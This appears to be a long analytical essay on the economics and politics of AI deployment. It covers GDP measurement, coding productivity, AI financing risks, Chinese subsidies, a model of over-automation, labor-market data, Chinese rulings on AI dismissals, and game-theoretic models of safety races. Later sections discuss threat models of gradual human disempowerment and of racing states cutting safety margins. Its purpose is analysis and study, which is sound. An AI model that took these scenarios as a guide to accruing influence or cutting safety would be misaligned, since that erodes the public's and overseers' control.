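The ten clerks in the invoice firm lost more than their wages. They may have become anxious or ill, moved away from friends, or seen skills that took years to learn become worthless. GDP doesn't directly include any of these harms, and it can even rise because of them, for example when a clerk pays for medical treatment or a moving van. If the clerks find new jobs at the same pay, the national accounts will show no sign of what they lost.

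GDP also misses benefits. If a family uses a free chatbot to translate a letter instead of paying a translator $50, consumer spending falls by $50, but the family still gets its translation and keeps the money. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so a fall in price can look like a fall in output. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, argues that conventional statistics largely miss the growth of the American AI economy and proposes a separate measure called "AI GDP."

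So a country could be gaining more from AI than its GDP suggests, or less. A separate measure of AI output would help count the services that GDP misses, but not the harm to the clerks. It could also make the race worse if governments competed to raise it.

### More code, but not much more software

Productivity statistics do not yet show a large gain from using AI. Soto and colleagues sorted American industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity grew faster in the most exposed group, but the trend in each group had been fairly steady over time, so AI does not appear to have changed it much. Experiments on single tasks nevertheless show substantial gains.

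In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examine how AI's gains on a task shrink on the way to a finished product. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

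| Measure | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but developers released only 30% more software. The release figure covers autocomplete and agents that work alongside a developer. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the figure excludes fully autonomous agents, which by design cannot release software directly.

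Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. Somebody still has to review the code, test it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the work that AI speeds up and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two matter equally, the output of one stage is

(½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the amount of code and H is the amount of human effort. Both start at 1, so output does too. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A becomes infinite, output rises by only 26%.

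Customers may be another bottleneck. The researchers found more new apps in most of the four online stores they examined, but in none of the stores did total use of new apps in the three months after launch increase. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study measures quality only indirectly, and it does not cover software that firms write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

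The bottlenecks may ease as agents become able to review and test code themselves. For now, a government that judges its progress by how much code is written or how many people use AI will overestimate what its spending has bought. It may gain more by helping firms reorganize the human work around AI than by spending the same money on more AI.

### Can revenue justify the spending?

Investors disagree about whether AI companies will earn enough to pay for their data centers. The case for spending is that sales are growing fast. In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers wrote that revenues at the top AI companies were tripling each year, and that the companies projected faster growth than Google, Amazon or Microsoft had when they were expanding rapidly.

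A rough calculation shows how long that growth would have to last. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. If the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return, this spending must bring in about $170 billion a year after running costs. If the companies spend the same amount every year, they will need about $860 billion a year by the fifth year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that these earnings start at $50 billion a year. They would pass $860 billion within three years if they tripled annually, but would take about seven years if they grew by 50% a year. The five-year lifespan is a simplification, since buildings last longer than chips, but spending at this rate pays off only if very fast growth continues for several years.

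Companies are borrowing much of the money before they know whether the investment will pay off. Large cloud companies will more than double the bonds they issue for AI in 2026, to over $305 billion, or about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that six companies have debts and commitments of just over $4 trillion, including leases, guarantees and promises to buy equipment. That total is the most they could owe, not a forecast of losses.

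The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) credits AI investment with supporting global growth but warns that its financing is "increasingly complex, circular and opaque." Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company that spends the money on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker then reports $10 billion in sales that it funded itself. If the AI company fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer. Fast-growing revenue is therefore good evidence of demand only when the money comes from people who use the AI.

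Share prices had already fallen sharply on worries about AI companies' prospects when the Bank of England issued its warning. Now Finance's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, explains that the Bank thought shares still looked expensive on some measures and depended heavily on technology companies making the profits investors expect. The fall shows that investors have become less confident, but it does not prove that the data centers are a waste. Higher interest rates, which the Bank blames partly on energy costs and the conflict in the Middle East, also lower share prices.

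A crash would hurt people who never bought AI shares. Baker attributes much of the recent growth in American consumer spending to stock market gains, so shops and restaurants would lose business if the market fell sharply. The boom may already be raising other people's borrowing costs, because AI companies compete with home buyers and governments for loans. The Bank of England thinks this may be pushing up real interest rates around the world. According to Baker, most analysts blame AI for most of the one-percentage-point rise in long-term US government borrowing rates over the past year, though Baker is not sure they are right.

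Even if the companies make a profit, the two countries together may not. If an American company spends heavily on data centers and takes a $1 billion contract in Brazil from China's Alibaba, it may profit, but Alibaba has lost the same contract. The only new benefit is the improvement in what the Brazilian customer gets. Conversely, investors can lose money on something useful. Many railroad companies went bankrupt in the 19th century, but trains kept running on their tracks. AI spending would leave less behind because chips become outdated much faster than tracks, although buildings and power lines would remain useful.

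### Subsidies and price wars in China

China's overspending is more likely to come from local governments and manufacturers than from the stock market. According to CSIS, China's AI investments are narrower and focus on manufacturing and consumer products, partly to avoid a bubble. But China often subsidizes a whole industry instead of chosen companies, and 80% of the competition for government support is at the local level.

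Tullock's model shows why this competition can be so wasteful. Suppose ten Chinese provinces each want to attract a group of AI companies that would bring taxes and jobs worth 100. Each province spends 9 on subsidies and data centers, for a total of 90, and expects a net gain of only 1. If the companies would have settled somewhere in China anyway, the country has spent 90 mainly to determine which province gets them.

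The clearest evidence comes from electric vehicles. Subsidies helped China build a large industry, but the industry's total profits fell by 33% from 2017 to 2024, according to CSIS. There are too many factories for the number of buyers, so each manufacturer cuts its prices to keep its factories busy, and its competitors have to follow. Unsold cars still count toward China's GDP as inventory in the year they are made.

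Support is also unpredictable. About a third of subsidized industries receive it for only one year, while a quarter receive it for more than a decade. Investors therefore demand higher returns, which makes capital more expensive for the companies and partly defeats the subsidies' purpose of making investment cheaper.

The same thing could happen in AI. Chinese models are far cheaper than American ones, which could be the result of a price war. But Chinese developers may instead be more efficient, or they may be giving models away to win customers for their cloud services. If they are selling below cost, Chinese investors and taxpayers are paying for part of the benefit that foreign users receive.

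Chinese officials call excessive competition "involution," a word for working harder without making progress. The State Council has acknowledged the problem of falling prices in industries with excessive subsidies, and the government has begun investigations, according to CSIS. A successful campaign against involution would raise profits, but it would also weaken China's position in the race, because low prices have made Chinese companies the preferred suppliers in many emerging markets.

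China's central government can order provinces to stop duplicating one another's projects, whereas no authority can order the United States and China to do the same. But the Chinese government has also set ambitious targets for AI adoption. A local official who has to show progress toward them may approve another data center even if one in the next province is half empty.

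## Why might each state automate work faster than serves its people?

A firm that replaces workers with AI no longer pays their wages. The workers then have less to spend, and other firms bear part of the lost sales. If enough firms do this, all of them may earn less than if they had automated more slowly. Each state could slow its firms down, but may decline to for fear of losing business to the other.

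### The layoff trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this argument. The model has one industry with several identical firms. Each firm starts with the same number of tasks and one worker per task, and its owner decides what share of the tasks to give to AI.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| w | Wage for one task | 1 |
| c | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.3 |
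| s | Saving from automating the task, w − c | 0.7 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products | 0.5 |
| η | Share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace | 0.3 |
| ℓ | Spending the industry loses per automated task, λ(1 − η)w | 0.35 |
| k | How quickly tasks become harder to automate | 1 |
| N | Number of firms | 2 |
| α | Share of its tasks that a firm automates | |

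A firm keeps the whole saving s, because it no longer pays the wage. It bears only its share, ℓ/N, of the lost spending, because all firms charge the same price and split the industry's sales equally. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, automating the next one costs an extra kα, for instance to connect the software to old records.

Another task is therefore worth automating as long as s is larger than ℓ/N + kα. Each firm stops at

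α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms decided together, they would count all of the lost spending and stop at

α = (s − ℓ) / k

The difference between the two rates is over-automation, or automation beyond the level the affected parties would choose together. In the example, each of the two firms automates 0.7 − 0.175 = 52.5% of its tasks, whereas together they would have chosen 0.7 − 0.35 = 35%.

Automating still raises profits in this example, but the gain is a quarter smaller than it could be. The gains below assume each firm starts with a wage bill of $1 million a year.

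| One firm's gain in annual profit | Rival automates 35% | Rival automates 52.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Firm automates 35% | $61,000 | $31,000 |
| Firm automates 52.5% | $77,000 | $46,000 |

A firm earns more by automating 52.5% of its work, whatever its rival does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the owners cannot escape it just by understanding it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also doubt that firms could make an agreement work. A firm cannot easily see how much work a competitor has automated, and punishing a competitor that has already dismissed its staff and paid for the new system does not undo the change.

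### More competitors and better AI

Competition usually protects customers by holding down prices. In this model, it also worsens over-automation, because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss in spending that its automation causes.

| Number of firms | Tasks automated | Gain in profit per $1 million of wages | Workers' total income (100 before automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | $61,000 | 75.5 |
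| 2 | 52.5% | $46,000 | 63.3 |
| 7 | 65% | $16,000 | 54.5 |
| Very many | 70% | $0 | 51 |

When there are very many firms, the owners make no extra profit, even though they automate twice as much as they would have if they had decided together. A monopolist would avoid this problem because it would bear the whole loss in spending. That is a weak argument for monopoly, since a real monopolist could also raise its prices.

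AI that produces more than a worker further widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would maximize their joint profit. A firm that automates more than its competitors can then take some of their sales, but if they all automate more, their market shares stay the same. Suppose each unit of output sells for $1.50 before automation, and AI produces 10% more per task than a worker. Two competing firms would then automate about 59% of their tasks, while the rate that maximizes their joint profit would still be 35%.

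### From two firms to two countries

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas do not apply their formula to states, so applying it to the United States and China is only an illustration. A country's dismissed workers do most of their shopping at home, so the country bears most of the lost spending. By contrast, two firms in one industry share the same customers, so each bears half of the loss. Treating the two countries as two firms, with N = 2, would therefore understate the share of the loss that each country bears.

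Let h be the share of lost spending that stays in the country. A government that chose for all of its firms, and cared only about their profits, would pick

α = (s − hℓ) / k

| Share of lost spending that stays at home | Tasks the government would automate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 35% |
| 85% | 40% |
| 50% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 63% |

If 85% of the lost demand stays at home, the government would automate about 40% of tasks, only five percentage points more than if it also counted the loss abroad. The gain in profit would be about 2% below its maximum. Much of the remaining 15% would fall on third countries rather than the rival. Lost demand abroad therefore explains little of any over-automation in a large economy, though it matters more for a small country that imports most of what it consumes.

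More importantly, governments may not limit how much their firms automate. With very many competing firms in each country, both countries automate 70% of tasks, although each government would prefer about 40%. A government could correct this with a tax or a rule. But under the same assumptions, a firm that automates 40% of tasks has costs about 6% higher than one that automates 70%, so a country that acts alone could lose orders where customers compare prices across borders.

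Whether this fear is a good reason to do nothing depends on how much business would move. Suppose each country gains $10 billion a year by restraining its firms, but loses $16 billion of business to the other if it restrains alone. If both restrain, each gains $10 billion. If only one does, it ends up $6 billion worse off and the other gains $16 billion, so the governments are in a prisoner's dilemma.

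If only $4 billion of business would move abroad, a country gains $6 billion by restraining its firms alone and $10 billion if both countries restrain theirs. It would gain only $4 billion if the other country showed restraint and it did not. Restraint is then the better choice whatever the rival does. In this example, a government needs an agreement only where the business it would lose is worth more than the benefit of restraint. That may be true for call centers and exporters, but it probably isn't for a hospital's billing office, because patients rarely choose a hospital abroad to save 6% on its paperwork.

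The American government's push for deregulation is consistent with a fear of losing business, but the race with China may be more a justification for that policy than its cause.

### New jobs

The model's results depend most on how much of their lost wages dismissed workers recover. In the example, new jobs and benefits replace 30% of those wages. If they replaced 90%, ℓ would fall from 0.35 to 0.05, and the two firms would automate 67.5% of tasks, compared with a joint optimum of 65%. Over-automation would shrink from 17.5 percentage points to 2.5.

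If dismissed workers found better-paid jobs than before, firms would automate too little, because each would receive only part of the workers' extra spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that earlier technologies often led eventually to higher wages, and that building data centers and power stations now creates skilled jobs. But they also cite research from the 1990s in which workers who lost their jobs suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Wages can rise overall while these workers earn less, because the new jobs may go to other people.

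Wages can also fall when many people are looking for work, and automation then saves employers less money. In the model, this slows automation but does not remove the gap, since each firm still ignores the spending it takes from others. If wages fell all the way to the cost of AI, firms would have no reason to automate, but their workers would be poor.

### Cheaper goods

The model includes owners' profits and workers' incomes but leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. In its basic version, each firm produces the same amount however much it automates. When people spend less, the price falls until everything sells, and customers keep the money that firms lose from the lower price.

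The earlier price of $1.50 is a reference for comparing these effects. When the two firms automate 52.5% of their tasks instead of 35%, the following changes occur for each unit sold.

| Group | Change per unit |
|---|---|
| Buyers, through a lower price | +6.1 cents |
| Owners, through lower profit | −1.5 cents |
| Workers, through lost income | −12.3 cents |

The buyers gain four times as much as the owners lose, although some of the buyers are the same workers. This weakens the claim that over-automation hurts everyone. The net result is still a loss of 7.7 cents, but nearly all of the harm is to people who lose their jobs and do not find equally good ones. Better chances of finding work would remove most of that harm, even if the owners never cooperated.

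Prices in a real economy do not always fall so smoothly. A restaurant with fewer customers may cut its staff's hours before it cuts its prices, which reduces output. A central bank can respond by lowering interest rates, and a government by spending more or cutting taxes. These measures would help most in a country whose main problem is too little spending. That describes China, with its unsold goods and falling prices, better than the United States, where prices are still rising quickly.

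### Owners' spending and other industries

In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits in the industry. If they spent 30% there, the two firms would automate about 49% of their tasks instead of 52.5%. The model also leaves out what happens to the money that firms pay for AI. Some of it becomes the wages of engineers and electricians, who spend it. AI companies' investment in data centers adds to demand too, as long as investors keep paying for it.

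Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think that looking at only one industry understates the problem, because a dismissed clerk spends less in every industry. They are right about the clerk, but buyers who save money on one product can spend it on another. A company that pays less for invoice processing might hire a salesperson. Including more industries adds both losses and offsetting gains, so the net effect could be to make the problem larger or smaller.

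The model also has only one period. In reality, dismissed workers retrain over several years, which makes over-automation a smaller problem later. But firms rarely reverse a large investment in automation, so an early mistake may last.

Cooperation between firms stops helping workers when AI becomes very easy to install. If k falls from 1 to 0.5 in the example, the two firms automate everything when they decide separately, but would automate 70% if they decided together. If k falls to 0.3, they would automate everything either way. This no longer meets the model's definition of over-automation, because the owners have no reason to regret their choice, yet workers' income is only 30% of what it was. A government that wanted to protect these workers would therefore need to care about them for their own sake.

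The model can include a government that gives weight to wages. In the original example, a government that valued a dollar of wages as much as 50 cents of profit would allow no automation. But this result leaves out the buyers' savings and assumes that dismissed workers recover only 30% of their pay, so it is a poor guide to policy.

### What the American labor market shows

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that if firms were already caught in this trap on a large scale, mass layoffs and falling profits should appear together. They accept that job losses have not reached that scale, but they cite some large layoffs. Block, a payments company, cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, predicted that most companies would come to the same view within a year. Technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people in 2025 and gave AI as a main reason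 in more than half of the cases.

These are less than 0.1% of American jobs. Companies also have an incentive to blame AI for layoffs, because investors may prefer to hear that a company has become more efficient than that it hired too many people or lost customers.

The latest U.S. figures show a weak job market but not mass unemployment. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, and revisions removed another 78,000 from the September and October figures, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) reports that employers had added an average of 71,000 jobs a month during 2026.

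The unemployment rate nevertheless fell to 4.0% because the labor force shrank by about 178,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Over the past year the labor force has lost 1 million people. Someone who has stopped looking for work does not count as unemployed, so the rate could stay low even if AI were pushing people out of the job market.

Economists disagree about how worrying this is. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics told clients the report was "awesomely strong," because nearly everyone who wants a job already has one. Dean Baker noted that job growth averaged 47,000 over the past three months, which by most estimates is enough to keep unemployment from rising when net immigration is close to zero. If they are right, employers are hiring slowly mainly because few people are available to hire.

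The industries that lost jobs do not point clearly to AI either.

| Industry | Change in jobs, November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Health care | +17,000 |
| Manufacturing | +13,000 |
| Construction | +8,000 |
| Financial activities | −5,000 |
| Retail | −6,000 |
| Government | −12,000 |
| Transportation and warehousing | −13,000 |
| Leisure and hospitality | −31,000 |

Leisure and hospitality lost the most jobs, although much of its work, such as cleaning hotel rooms and serving meals, cannot be done by chatbots. Financial firms, which have much office work that AI can do, lost only 5,000 jobs. According to Rainey, AI investment helped manufacturing grow. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. One month's figures are also too uncertain to conclude much from.

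Pay is a clearer problem. Hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by about 3.7%, so an hour's pay buys slightly less than before. AI could be part of the reason if it makes workers easier to replace, but tariffs, energy costs and interest rates could also explain it. Prices rising at that rate also suggest that the United States as a whole is not short of customers.

National averages could hide harm to particular groups. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite early evidence that AI is affecting entry-level workers most. A firm that stops hiring graduates doesn't lay anyone off, and many graduates look for other work, stay in education or live with their parents. The unemployment rate would change little at first, but the country could later run short of experienced staff.

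### What the Chinese labor market shows

China's urban unemployment rate averaged 5.2% in 2025 (Li, 2026, *China drafts policies to buoy job market amid tech, trade shift*). This figure leaves out the countryside, so it is not directly comparable with the American rate. It also predates most of this year's improvement in AI agents.

Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026) reports that more than 30% of Chinese manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan (roughly $3 million) had adopted AI by the end of 2025. It also reports that new advertisements for AI-related jobs on Maimai, a recruitment platform, rose by 789% in the first seven months of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Without the starting number, that percentage doesn't show how many advertisements were added, and one company may advertise the same job several times. Most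 people who lose assembly-line jobs could not work as AI engineers anyway.

Better data on AI adoption would help. In *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (2026), a research review, Li Lixing and Wang Anqi of Peking University conclude that AI's effects on inequality depend on whether firms actually use it, which tasks it takes over, and how firms reorganize. They call for better measures of actual adoption and more research on young people and entry-level jobs.

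### Chinese courts and AI dismissals

Chinese courts have ruled against several employers who replaced workers with AI. These rulings make such replacements harder, which suggests that rivalry between states does not make restraint impossible.

A graphic designer named Wei had worked for a technology company in Guangzhou for more than three years when the company abolished the post in a reorganization, arguing that AI could do the work. It paid about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 yuan in place of notice. Wei sued, and a district court ordered the company to pay about 35,000 yuan more for unlawful dismissal. The Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the ruling, as China National Radio's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026) reports.

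Chinese law lets an employer end a contract when a major change in "objective circumstances", such as a relocation or merger, makes the contract impossible to carry out. Judge Chen Shiyuan explained that such a change must be outside the employer's control, but this company had chosen to reorganize. It still needed designers, and it could not prove that it had offered Wei training or seriously discussed another post. In Chen's view, employers may not pass the ordinary risks of new technology on to their workers.

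The ruling does not ban dismissing workers because AI has taken over their jobs. Chen said each case depends on whether the takeover was unforeseeable, irresistible and beyond the employer's reasonable control. A company might win if it tried to retrain its staff and could show that it had no suitable work for them.

Wei also received money rather than the job. The extra 35,000 yuan was about four months' pay, judging by the payment in place of notice. That is about 7% of the designer's wages over five years, if the AI system lasts that long. In the two-firm example, a payment of that size would reduce automation from 52.5% to about 47%, because dismissals would cost more and dismissed workers would have more to spend. The effect is modest, but many employers may prefer retraining people to risking a lawsuit.

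A court in Hangzhou also ordered a company to pay 260,000 yuan to a worker whose job AI had taken over, and a court in Beijing reached a similar decision, according to Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal*. The article adds that French law lists technological change among the valid economic reasons for a dismissal. Most private employers in the United States can dismiss workers at will, so their workers usually have no comparable claim. The New York Times' *AI大国を目指す中国が｢AIリストラ｣を許さない理由* (2026) treats the rulings as a sign of what the Chinese government wants.

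### The Chinese government's guidelines

In October 2026 the Chinese government published 18 measures on AI and employment. The State Council's *Opinion No. 29* (2026) tells officials to be cautious about the scope, strength and pace of AI use in labor-intensive industries, and to promote AI first in dangerous jobs and jobs with too few workers. This is sensible, because a firm that buys a welding robot when it cannot find a welder does not lay anyone off.

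The guidelines also call for officials who review certain AI projects that could cost many jobs to assess the risk to employment at the same time and plan support for the workers. Firms that introduce AI on a large scale are to consider an "unemployment buffer period," in which they warn workers in advance and help them move to other jobs. Zhang and Fan (2026), in *China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses*, describe these measures as a shift from dealing with layoffs afterward to limiting them beforehand.

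Wei Qijia, a researcher at a Chinese government institute, has suggested regulating job losses that bring no matching benefit to society, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs*. Such losses are close to the idea of over-automation. The economist Cai Fang, quoted in the same article, considers AI's effect on jobs highly uncertain and wants policies in place before it arrives.

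But the guidelines only weakly limit automation. They only encourage firms to adopt the buffer period, and set no maximum number of dismissals, no penalty for firms that automate and no budget for supporting workers. A private firm that buys office software probably has no project for officials to review. The same document promotes the AI Plus initiative and includes measures meant to make AI cheaper for small firms. A local official who has to raise AI adoption and protect employment may find adoption easier to measure.

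The Chinese government also has domestic reasons for caution. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) describes workers as vulnerable because national leaders are pushing AI while the economy is sluggish. In June, the State Council made stable employment in labor-intensive industries a priority for 2026 to 2030, according to *China unveils ‘employment-first’ plan that includes developing new AI-related jobs* (Huang). Dismissed factory workers could threaten political stability, and low wages make rapid automation less profitable.

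Even so, the rulings and guidelines are evidence against the claim that rivalry prevents restraint. China introduced them even though the United States had not promised to do the same. It seems to have judged, at least for some industries, that the benefits at home outweigh the business it might lose. The evidence would be stronger if the government enforced the guidelines against an important exporter.

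American politicians may respond differently. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Xinhua that Democrats, who are about to take control of Congress, will probably propose job incentives and more education and training. Training would not directly stop firms from automating, but it could help dismissed workers recover more of their lost income.

### When a state no longer needs its people's work

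A government might protect workers because it cares about them or because it needs them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the need has mattered more than people realize, and that AI could remove that need. It describes how people could lose their influence through many separate decisions to use AI because it is cheaper or better, even if no AI system rebels and nobody plans to seize power.

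States have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. A government had to educate its people if it wanted a productive economy, and give them some say in how it spent their taxes if it wanted them to pay willingly. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence helps explain the spread of public schooling and voting rights. They argue that autocratic governments in South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law, which contributed to democracy two generations later.

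Dictators depend on people too, because they need officials and police officers to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. AI that did this work would not refuse unless its designers had built it to.

Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their people, may show what happens when a government depends less on its citizens. Their rulers can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal, and have less need to listen to anyone else. If AI companies came to pay most taxes, other governments could be in a similar position.

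Kulveit and colleagues expect a country that relies on people for economic development, administration or defense to fall behind one that gives more of this work to AI. A government may automate even if it doesn't want to make its citizens unnecessary, because it fears that a rival will automate first and become richer. Each country would then gradually reduce its dependence on people, and no single step would look like a decision to take power away from them.

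Existing laws may also speed up automation. Employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social contributions for their workers, while few comparable rules or charges apply to AI. For example, an American employer who pays a clerk $50,000 also owes about $3,800 in payroll taxes. Software that costs $52,000 a year would be cheaper for the firm, even though it costs more than the clerk's wage. Governments could correct this by taxing labor and software more equally, without slowing useful automation.

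Expectations can also speed up automation beyond what serves people. If students believe that AI will soon do accountants' work, fewer will study accounting. Firms will then find fewer accountants to hire and have more reason to buy AI, even if it is not yet as good as an accountant. People may also respond too late, because they could be growing richer while they lose influence.

### Could owners and voters keep their power?

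One reply is that people can have economic power without working. They can own shares in AI companies, or their governments can tax AI income and give them some of the revenue. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people could remain prosperous in this way for some time.

There might well be enough money. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. AI then doubles output but cuts total wages to 20.

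| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Income from capital, including AI | 40 | 180 |
| Tax on wages at 30% | 18 | 6 |
| Tax on capital income at 30% | 12 | 54 |

The government's revenue rises from 30 to 60. It could replace all 28 of the workers' lost after-tax income and still have 32 left for everything else. Alternatively, if ordinary households owned a third of the capital, they would earn 60 from it before tax, as much as all workers had earned in wages.

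But the share of revenue from wages falls from 60% to 10%. The government can more easily afford to support people, but it needs their work less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution only moves the problem from the economy to the state. A person who depends on a monthly government payment has less bargaining power than one whose taxes fund the government.

Ownership offers more independence, but many people own little besides their home, and a clerk whose only asset is a job would receive nothing. The value of property also depends on the state's willingness to protect it. A government that needed nobody's cooperation could raise the tax on shares or confiscate them.

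Democratic institutions may be sturdier than this suggests. Pensioners no longer work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one while saving much of the revenue for its citizens. Other countries with strong courts and elections may be able to handle AI income the same way. But both examples are imperfect, because pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves, and Norway still needs its citizens to run its hospitals, schools and ministries.

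Every modern state has so far depended on its people's work. Kulveit and colleagues note that labor's share of American GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century, through many waves of automation. Their argument concerns AI that can do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people, which today's systems cannot yet do. A large and lasting fall in labor's share would be a sign that the argument had begun to apply.

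Competition between states could also make AI income harder to tax. If the software that replaces a country's clerks belongs to a foreign company, the government loses the income tax on their wages and may have little right to tax the company's profits. If a government taxed AI income heavily at home, the next data center might go to another country. Competition would therefore give governments a reason to keep that tax low, just as it gives them a reason to let firms automate freely. People can probably secure shares, tax rules and voting rights more easily while employers and governments still need their work than after AI has replaced it.

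## Does a shared danger make rivals slow down?

When a country automates too fast, its own workers suffer most of the harm. But an AI disaster could hurt both countries, for instance if agents running banks' payment systems failed worldwide. That shared danger seems to give each government a selfish reason to be careful. Researchers have modeled whether this reason is strong enough to slow a race, and they disagree. Most of their models are about building or releasing very powerful AI, so they apply to ordinary deployment only where their assumptions fit it.

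### Trading safety for speed

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Several later models build on theirs. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

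Suppose one team has a capability of 0.8 and chooses a safety level of 0.6, for a score of 0.2. A team with a capability of 0.7 can beat it by choosing a safety level of 0.4, for a score of 0.3, but this raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 60%.

How much risk teams take depends on how much they mind losing to a rival. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams.

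| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The danger falls when capability varies more (a higher μ), because skimping on safety then has less effect on who wins. It also falls when the teams are less hostile (a lower enmity). Extra teams usually increase the danger. With five teams, a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is at least 60%, regardless of how much the teams know.

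Knowing more about capabilities can raise the danger. In the third row, the chance of disaster is zero if the teams know nothing and 42% if they know everything. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it took more care, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking.

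### When seeing a rival's progress helps

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a biological weapon or a powerful AI system. If one state's performance is ahead by k, it wins with probability

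1 / (1 + exp(−mk))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead brings victory. A state that is 0.2 ahead wins 55% of the time if m is 1 and 98% of the time if m is 20.

When rival states learn each other's AI capability, they compete less if they are far apart but cut safety to win if they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the calming effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so it is usually safer for both states to know each other's capability than for each to know only its own.

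Fear of a rival whose progress is unknown can keep a state from slowing down, even when the danger is shared. During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged the US government to delay while scientists did more calculations. The government went ahead, partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

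A small lead in economic deployment is probably not very decisive, because a country whose factories adopt AI slightly faster will not win every customer. Openness about progress is therefore more likely to calm this race than it is to calm a race for a single breakthrough.

But when two countries deploy AI, even the one that is behind can cause an accident, a danger that a race for one invention may lack. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race is more dangerous when the loser has more influence on safety relative to the winner. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, reach a more reassuring result for states that are only moderately hostile, or whose laggard is not very capable. The laggard then does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. That would offer little reassurance if the laggard could catch up quickly by downloading a rival's open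 model.

### Deploying at a loss

A government may also know that deployment is a bad bet and go ahead anyway. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that could each deploy AGI. Whichever deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Their payoffs are

L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

F = SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of AGI if it is safe, π is the probability that it is safe, and S is the follower's share of the value. D is the loss each state would suffer in a disaster. I is the leader's investment.

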